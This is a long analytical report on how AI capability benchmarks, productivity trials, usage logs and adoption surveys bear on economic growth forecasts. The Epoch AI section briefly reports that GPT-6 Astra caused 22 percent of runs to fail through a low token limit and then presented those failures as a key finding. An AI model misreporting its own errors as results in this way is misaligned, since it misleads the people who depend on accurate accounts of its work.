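Models lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, such as black squares in more than half of its PDFs. A general instruction to check the work and look at the finished pages eliminated the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. These models are more than a year old, so their scores are mainly useful as a starting point.

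Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their test, GDPx, covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to track the best models, but forecasting growth requires an average across the economy, and GDPval's selection by share of GDP is better for that.

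### The Remote Labor Index

The 2.5 percent comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test made up of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Most of the projects came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

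The researchers first tried grading with detailed checklists. They found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they switched to an overall judgement. An evaluator compares the AI's work with the freelancer's and chooses one of three ratings:

1. It is worse, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It fulfils the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
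3. A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better than the freelancer's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94 percent of the time. But nearly every project failed, so evaluators would agree on most of them even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree 95 percent of the time.

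The rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results up to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has the most recent ones.

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
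| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

Part of the increase comes from a better setup for the models. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety provided more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Firms can set up AI in the same way, so the combined improvement from models and setup is the relevant one for an economic forecast.

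Judging the results is hard work. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the model in the right software. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average matched human ratings of older models. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent. It also overrated Opus 4.8 by a factor of more than two. If AI can't reliably check such work, firms have to pay people to check it.

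The two tests' results differ so much partly because the tests sample different work and judge it by different standards. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Few of their own projects are of that kind, and many require the model to operate design or video software. GDPval's graders ranked whatever they received, while the evaluators of the freelance projects also judged whether a client would accept the work. Neither score measures how well AI does office work in general.

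### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version.

METR pays skilled professionals to complete each task as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times, and in most cases a program scores the result. METR fits a curve to the scores:

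*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *P* is the agent's chance of success, and *β* determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one-half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates to see how long the horizon takes to double.

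Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days, about six and a half months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from that November. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026.

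If the horizon had doubled every seven months from o3's 110 minutes, it would have reached just under five hours by February. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice as long, which suggests that progress has sped up. But its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge such a model. METR (2026) described even the larger set as "nearly saturated". When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

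The human times are uncertain too. METR thinks it overestimates how long experts need, because the people it hires don't know the project, which makes the horizons too long. But it also leaves out attempts where people gave up or failed, which makes the tasks look easier than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included these attempts, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of this analysis, so METR's data are better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of exactly how long a task they can handle.

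The same increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending an AI system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

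Outside software, the time a job takes a person does not always predict how hard it is for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate on freelance projects does not fall as the projects take people longer. Models fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some that take people a long time, such as digital art. A 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean that AI can do half of all 12-hour jobs.

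### From 50 percent to 99 percent

Few employers would hand over work without a check if half of it came back wrong. To estimate horizons at higher success rates, one can use the model in the philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, in which the risk of failure per minute is constant. An agent's chance of success is then

*P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

To find the task length for a required success rate *p*, solve for *t*:

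*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

For 80 percent this gives 0.32*h*, about a third of the 50 percent horizon. For 99 percent it gives 0.0145*h*, about a seventieth.

METR's data don't fit this model closely. Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, while the model predicts a factor of 3.1. Later researchers fitted a more flexible curve, 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*), which is the same as Ord's when *κ* is 1. A *κ* below 1 means the risk of failure per minute appears to fall as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and reports that Ord now thinks the risk probably isn't constant.

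The choice of curve matters a great deal for reliable work. This table applies three of them to a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours:

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
| METR's curve, with an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon | 2.4 hours | 3.5 minutes |
| Falling failure rate, *κ* = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds |

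The 99 percent figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Zhao argues that these curves can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant risk of failure on each task. Across both halves, it succeeds on 50 percent of 2.6-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate based on that result would predict 7 percent success on ten-hour tasks, but the true average is 25 percent, nearly all of it from the easier half. The risk therefore seems to fall as a task goes on, even though it is constant within each task.

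Repeated attempts at the same task show how much differences between tasks matter. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome. If attempts succeeded or failed independently, the figure would be about 60 percent.

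Zhao also cites an analysis of METR's data that corrects for differences between tasks and finds that the risk of failure rises during a task. This correction assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption in four experiments with two openly available models. When the task had twice as many steps, the models were less accurate even on the early steps both versions shared. METR's data record only how each attempt ends, and Zhao shows that such data can fit the assumption even if it is false. Researchers can test the assumption by scoring agents at the same point in tasks that begin alike.

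The differences between tasks partly help firms. If an agent failed at random on half of all two-hour tasks, someone would have to check every result. But if it nearly always succeeds on some kinds of task and nearly always fails on others, a firm can find out which kinds it does well and give it only those. METR repeats exactly the same task, which firms rarely do, so how well this works depends on how similar a firm's tasks are to one another.

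### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind the GATE growth model, has tested AI on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI tasks that the organisation does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against the requirements for employees. The score is the share of requirements met, and only a score of 100 percent means that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

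In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Although Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, it produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

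*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

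A model can average 82 percent and still complete no tasks, because missing one requirement fails the task. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. If that chance is 65 percent, the model meets all ten about 1 percent of the time. At 82 percent it meets all ten 14 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it does so 60 percent of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, and the last few may be the hardest. But the calculation shows how a model could improve for a long time without taking over any tasks and then quickly take over many.

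Epoch's method also makes a score of zero more likely. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that leaves out tasks AI can already do doesn't measure how much of the work AI has taken over.

The same models do very well on ordinary benchmarks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, ahead of all other models at the time. Hong, Burnham and Bye give three reasons why such results can differ from performance at work: benchmarks often measure progress against earlier AI instead of against people, they tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. In November, Fable 5.2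 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch's work.

Epoch is a small organisation whose staff do unusually open-ended work, so its results don't generalise to the whole economy. The results are more relevant to forecasts in which AI speeds up research, because a large part of research is planning experiments and interpreting what they show.

### What the tests leave out

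| Test | Source of the tasks | What counts as success | Work it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals' own work in 44 occupations | An expert finds the AI's version at least as good | Conversations, tacit knowledge, firms' own software |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | A client would accept it, and it matches the freelancer's work | Contact with people, results that take time to appear |
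| METR's time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Usually, a program scores the result as correct | Unclear goals, knowledge of an existing project |
| Epoch AI | The organisation's own tasks | The result meets every requirement for employees | Other employers' work |

The first three tests give the AI a clear description of the task and everything it needs. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, ask a colleague for a missing file and notice that last year's method no longer applies. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context in a version of GDPval, the models did worse. In METR's test, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or outside contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster.

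Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this gap with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He estimates METR horizons for the companies' models from their scores on Epoch's index. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon observed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one observed inside Google. His figures imply internal horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The size of the gap is uncertain because the long horizons are extrapolations, not METR measurements, and because some requests inside a company may be impossible even for a person. Still, measurement error alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a gap this large.

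Both tests leave out almost all coordination with other people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required contact with others, and GDPval has no tasks that depend on communication. Managers, salespeople and teachers spend much of their day on such work, so a high score on either test would be weak evidence that AI could replace them.

Designers also have to choose tasks they can grade, and AI tends to do better on these. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new METR results that include more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests for AI, and METR's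 staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the view that AI's abilities carry over only partly from work with clear answers to work that needs judgement.

### Cost, speed and human help

In other respects the tests make AI look less useful than it is. A quality score doesn't measure the time saved when AI finishes in an hour what takes a person two days, and AI is still getting faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

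Whether a given success rate saves money depends on what failed attempts cost. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5. Suppose a client spends that amount on every project and hires a freelancer at the average price of $633 whenever the AI fails. With Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 percent, the average cost is

150 + 0.842 × 633 = $683

This is more than the freelancer alone would cost. With Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent and the same budget, the average falls to $522, a saving of about 18 percent before the cost of checking. Actual costs could be lower, since many projects don't use the whole budget and a client can choose projects that suit AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is also considerably cheaper per token than Fable 5.1. On a typical $200 project, however, the same calculation gives an average cost of $267, so using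 AI would lose money.

Mazeika and colleagues measure savings by what they call autoflation, the fall in the total cost of all projects when the client uses the cheapest successful method for each. This excludes money spent on failed attempts, so it shows what a client would save if it knew in advance which projects AI could do.

The tests also score AI working alone, while many firms would have an employee correct its output. A report that meets 82 percent of Epoch's requirements fails the test but could still save an employee hours. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the savings on GDPval tasks by assuming that an expert reviews the model's work, has the model try again if the work is poor, and does the task by hand if that fails too. They found that this could save time and money compared with an expert working alone, even with the models of 2025. They calculated these savings from success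 rates and average times, though, and trials with human users are a better test of whether people save that much in practice.

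## How much time AI saves when people use it

A model's test score does not determine how much time it saves, because users have to decide when to use it, write instructions, wait for the answer, check it and fix any mistakes. Someone who already does the job quickly also has less to gain. Forecasters therefore need to compare people doing the same kind of work with and without AI to estimate the gain per task, which is one of the four inputs in the task formula.

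### Trials, rollouts and usage logs

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks a person may use it. With enough people or tasks, the groups differ only in their access to AI, so a difference in working time shows AI's effect. In a staggered rollout, a firm gives an AI tool to some employees months before others, and researchers compare the groups while only one has it. This works if both groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace, which may not be true if managers give the tool to their best teams first.

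Usage logs cover many more kinds of work than trials do, and usually newer models, but they record only the work people did with AI. Without a comparison group, researchers have to estimate how long that work would have taken without AI, and they often ask a language model to make the estimate.

Having access to AI also has a different effect from using it. Suppose support staff use a new assistant in half of their conversations, and their average conversation becomes 10 percent shorter. Access then saves 10 percent across all conversations, while use saves 20 percent in the conversations where staff used the assistant. The 20 percent figure is the right one for a growth forecast, because the forecast's adoption rate already accounts for the conversations without AI.

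### Customer support and writing

The two studies behind Acemoglu's 27 percent saving used AI that is now several generations old. In one, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed the staggered rollout of a customer support assistant built on a GPT model from before ChatGPT. The study covered 5,179 people, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that staff using the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour, which means 12 percent less time per issue. New and less skilled staff gained the most, while the most skilled gained little.

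In a randomised trial by Noy and Zhang, 453 professionals wrote short pieces such as press releases and reports. Those with ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, took 40 percent less time, and graders rated their texts higher. The assignments required no knowledge of a particular employer or customer, so they suited a chatbot unusually well.

In customer support, AI can shorten conversations without solving more problems. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial at the online retailer Alibaba of an assistant the company developed in 2023. Staff with access to it finished chats faster and received better ratings, but there was no significant change in how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. Among the fifth of staff with the best ratings before the trial, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, a loss of quality that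 a count of chats per hour would not show. These workers handled several chats at once, and using AI kept them away from each chat for longer.

### Experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that AI can also slow people down. For this METR trial, they recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects with strict quality standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

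The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Their mistake is a reason to distrust other estimates based on users' own reports of time saved.

Screen recordings help explain the result. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well. Becker and colleagues point out that programmers may gain more from AI on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also cite two trials in which AI made programmers faster on set assignments: the Copilot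 experiment that Acemoglu left out of his main estimate, and one that found a 21 percent gain.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were becoming common. It included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9 percent slowdown, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI saved no time.

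METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many developers kept the work AI helps with most out of the trial. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. To illustrate the bias, suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and doesn't affect the rest. The average saving is 25 percent, but if the developer holds back half of the tasks AI helps with, the measured saving is only 17 percent.

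*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) avoids this problem by giving all participants the same series of edits to a social media app's design. Product managers saved time with tools that generate designs from written instructions, but only on the simpler edits. Professional designers saved no significant time overall and saved time only on the most complex edit. As in customer support, the people with less expertise gained more.

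Company records suggest much larger gains from agents. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. The assumption is doubtful because developers in METR's first trial produced 47 percent more code with AI on tasks expected to take the same amount of work, and still took longer to finish.

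### Do newer models save more time?

Most trials test a single tool, so they can't show how savings change as models improve. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or without AI. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract, took 26 minutes on average. Each task paid $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

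Access to any of the models raised base pay per minute by 81 percent. Since base pay was the same for every acceptable assignment, this measures speed. Merali then compared working times with the models' release dates and found that log time fell by 0.0069 per month. Over a year, the saving is

1 − e^(−12 × 0.0069) = 0.08

or 8 percent. Merali attributes 56 percent of this progress to more computing power in training and the rest to better algorithms, but the estimated effect of computing power is too imprecise to exclude zero.

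The 8 percent may also include some of the difference between working with AI and working without it, as well as progress between models. Merali set the release date for the group without AI to zero months, the same value as for a model released in November 2022. Because that group took longer, newer models would appear to save more time than older ones even if all 13 models saved the same amount.

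Time savings were much smaller on assignments that required several steps and outside tools, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants had only a basic chatbot for these, so the result is weak evidence of how much time today's agents save.

Newer models made people faster but did not improve the quality of their work in the same way. On assignments that involved only analysis and writing, people averaged 3.5 out of 7 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whether the model was weak or strong. The strongest models scored above 6 working alone, so people who used them made the result worse. Firms might therefore gain more by letting AI do such work alone, but only if they can tell in advance which work doesn't need a person's corrections.

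### A forecast of 20 percent in ten years

Merali uses these results to forecast American productivity with Acemoglu's formula. Workers with AI start out 1.813 times as productive as those without it, and each year of model progress cuts their time by another 8 percent. After five years, which Merali takes as typical of the decade, the gain is

1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.751

or 175 percent more output per hour. Merali multiplies this by the share of tasks exposed to AI and by the labour share, using Acemoglu's values for both:

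0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9 percent

This is about 30 times Acemoglu's own result. The table recalculates it with different assumptions.

| Change to the calculation | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 19.9% |
| Only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating, as in Acemoglu's forecast | 4.6% |
| The gain is stated as time saved (64%), as in Acemoglu's forecast | 7.2% |
| Both of the changes above | 1.7% |
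| Models stop improving | 9.2% |
| The gain is taken from year ten instead of year five | 36% |

The profitability filter, which Acemoglu sets at 23 percent, makes the most difference. Merali drops it because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage. That is reasonable for the cost of a chatbot's answer, but it leaves out a firm's other costs. Dropping the filter also leaves the formula with no adoption share, which amounts to assuming that people use AI for every exposed task.

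The units matter almost as much, because Acemoglu's 27 percent is a cut in cost, which can't exceed 100 percent, while Merali's 175 percent is a rise in output. Merali's figure is equivalent to a 64 percent cut in working time. Using the rise in output is correct only if the elasticity of substitution is two, meaning that spending shifts strongly towards whatever becomes cheaper. With the elasticity of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues assume, the gain would be just under 10 percent.

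Merali's calculation is cautious in two other ways. It uses the speed-up in year five, though models would have improved further by the end of the decade, and it keeps exposure at 20 percent, though better models could probably help with more tasks. So the 20 percent forecast isn't an upper limit, but its size depends more on the missing filter and the choice of units than on the trial's finding about newer models.

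### Savings estimated from conversations

In a 2025 study for Anthropic, Tamkin and McCrory had Claude read logs of 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent. The savings ranged from 20 percent for checking diagnostic images to 96 percent for planning a curriculum, which took 11 minutes instead of 4.5 hours.

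The table gives the main results as logarithms, so 0.30 means 26 percent less time, 0.45 means 36 percent less, and 1.6 means 80 percent less.

| Study | AI used | Result | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | GPT model from before ChatGPT | 14% more issues resolved per hour | 0.13 |
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 40% less time | 0.51 |
| Becker and colleagues | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 19% more time | −0.17 |
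| METR, returning developers | Agents of late 2025 | 18% less time | 0.20 |
| METR, new developers | Agents of late 2025 | 4% less time | 0.04 |
| Merali | 13 models up to 2025 | 81% more base pay per minute | 0.59 |
| Tamkin and McCrory | Claude in 2025 | 80% less time | 1.61 |

Korinek and colleagues assume a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 for mid-2026, based on field trials and the experience of leading firms. This is about a quarter of Tamkin and McCrory's figure of 1.6. Using 1.6 instead of 0.45 in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario for 2030 would raise the gain in total factor productivity from about 3 percent to about 8 percent. In *The AI Productivity Gap*, Adhikari (2026) attributes most of the difference between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's growth estimates to the same disagreement about how much AI speeds up work.

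Claude's time estimates are uncertain but informative. Tamkin and McCrory tested them on 1,000 software tasks with recorded working times. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, although Claude saw only each task's title and description. Claude also tended to overestimate, which a rank correlation doesn't capture because it measures only how well the estimates order tasks from shortest to longest.

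### Why logs show larger savings than trials

Newer models probably explain only a small part of the gap. At Merali's rate of 8 percent a year, raising the gain from 0.45 to 1.6 would take about 14 years of progress. The rate may be higher for agents, but the gap also has several other causes.

People choose when to use AI, and they tend to choose work it does well. METR (2026) had a language model estimate the time saved in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026. The staff worked an estimated 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI on these tasks. But someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. METR regards its figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

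AI also changes which tasks people do. Suppose a programmer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five. If AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, the programmer goes from finishing four documents and 0.8 of a code change a day to finishing four of each. A log of AI use would contain only the code changes and show a fivefold speed-up, equivalent to Tamkin and McCrory's 80 percent time saving. This example is adapted from METR (2026), where the value of the work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. By that measure, the programmer's output rises only 2.2-fold, because each additional code change is worth less than the one before.

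Some of the extra work is worth very little. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Anthropic's staff said they would not otherwise have done 27 percent of the work they did with Claude. METR also argues that Tamkin and McCrory apply time savings too broadly. Claude may translate a paragraph five times as fast as a person, but a translator's other work in the same official task category may not speed up nearly as much.

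Conversation logs also don't record the work people do afterward. Tamkin and McCrory's average task takes 84 minutes without AI and 17 minutes with it. If the user then spends another 37 minutes checking and correcting, the log gain falls from 1.6 to 0.45, which is the top of the range from trials and leading firms. Other people may have to do some of this checking. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than those gains.

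AI saves no time if the user can't use the result. *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, later added success rates to the estimates. This correction cuts the implied boost to American labour productivity from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*.

Trials can understate the time saved when people run several agents at once. METR's first two trials timed tasks done one after another, but the METR employee with the largest estimated savings ran more than two agents at once on average. For typical AI use in 2026, gains of 0.30 to 0.45 are better supported than a gain of 1.6, but they may be too low for people who have reorganised their work around agents.

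AI can save a lot of time on single tasks but little time over a whole working week. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey in which people who had used generative AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8 percent of their working time. About half of them saved almost nothing. An average saving of 3.8 percent would result if AI cut the time by 80 percent on tasks that would otherwise take up less than 5 percent of working time, or by 30 percent on tasks that would take up about 13 percent. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4 percent.

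Workers may also keep the saved time for themselves. An employee who finishes a report an hour early and takes a longer lunch is better off, but the employer gets the same output for the same number of paid hours.

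## Adoption and the tasks that remain

AI saves so little of the average working week mainly because most people use it for only a small part of their work. Output also depends on tasks that AI can't do, and these limit it more as other work gets cheaper. For both reasons, even very capable AI could add little to output for years.

### Firms, workers and hours

The best-known American figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10 percent had by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18 percent. The jump comes from the new wording, so it doesn't measure how fast AI is spreading.

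Under the new wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026 (table in Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). The bureau then changed the question again because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

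Large firms use AI more than small ones. In Willison's averages of six surveys up to October, 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21 to 23 percent of firms with fewer than 20. The share of firms that use AI therefore understates the share of workers employed by such firms. In the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure was 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees. Only about one in ten of the firms contacted that winter responded. The survey still collected 117,000 answers, but its results could be too high if firms that use AI are more willing to answer questions about it.

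Surveys of workers find more users. In the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI for their job, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives their figures for working hours.

| Measure (United States) | Period | Share |
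|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | mid-June 2026 | 20.6% |
| The same, weighted by employment | winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | spring 2026 | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | spring 2026 | 39% |
| Working hours in which people used it | spring 2026 | 6.3% |
| Working hours it saved | spring 2026 | 2.2% |

The share of firms that use AI is more than three times the share of work hours spent using it, because a firm counts as a user even if only a few employees use AI for an hour a week. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms with AI used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Even workers who had used AI in the past week did so for only about 16 percent of their hours (6.3 divided by 39.2). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which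 surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69 percent of firms used AI but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Other published figures are higher still because they cover different firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 56 percent of the American customers of Ramp, a payments company, paid for an AI product in September. This figure leaves out firms that use only free tools, and a payment doesn't show that anyone used the product.

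Hours are the most useful measure of adoption for growth forecasts, because the task formula uses the share of exposed work that people do with AI. That share is the percentage of work hours in which people use AI, divided by the percentage of work that is exposed. If people use AI in 6.3 percent of work hours, the adoption share is about 32 percent when 20 percent of work is exposed and 13 percent when half is. Both are above the 10 percent that Korinek and colleagues assume for mid-2026.

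The survey also implies that AI saves 26 percent of the time on tasks where workers use it, since work that took 6.3 percent of hours with AI would have taken 8.5 percent without it. This saving is at the bottom of the range that Korinek and colleagues use. If workers put all the saved time to equally good use, total factor productivity (TFP) would already be about 1.3 percent higher (2.2 percent times a labour share of 0.6), twice what Acemoglu expects after ten years. This is only a weak reason to doubt his forecast, because workers estimated the savings themselves, and the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

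### Who uses AI and who doesn't

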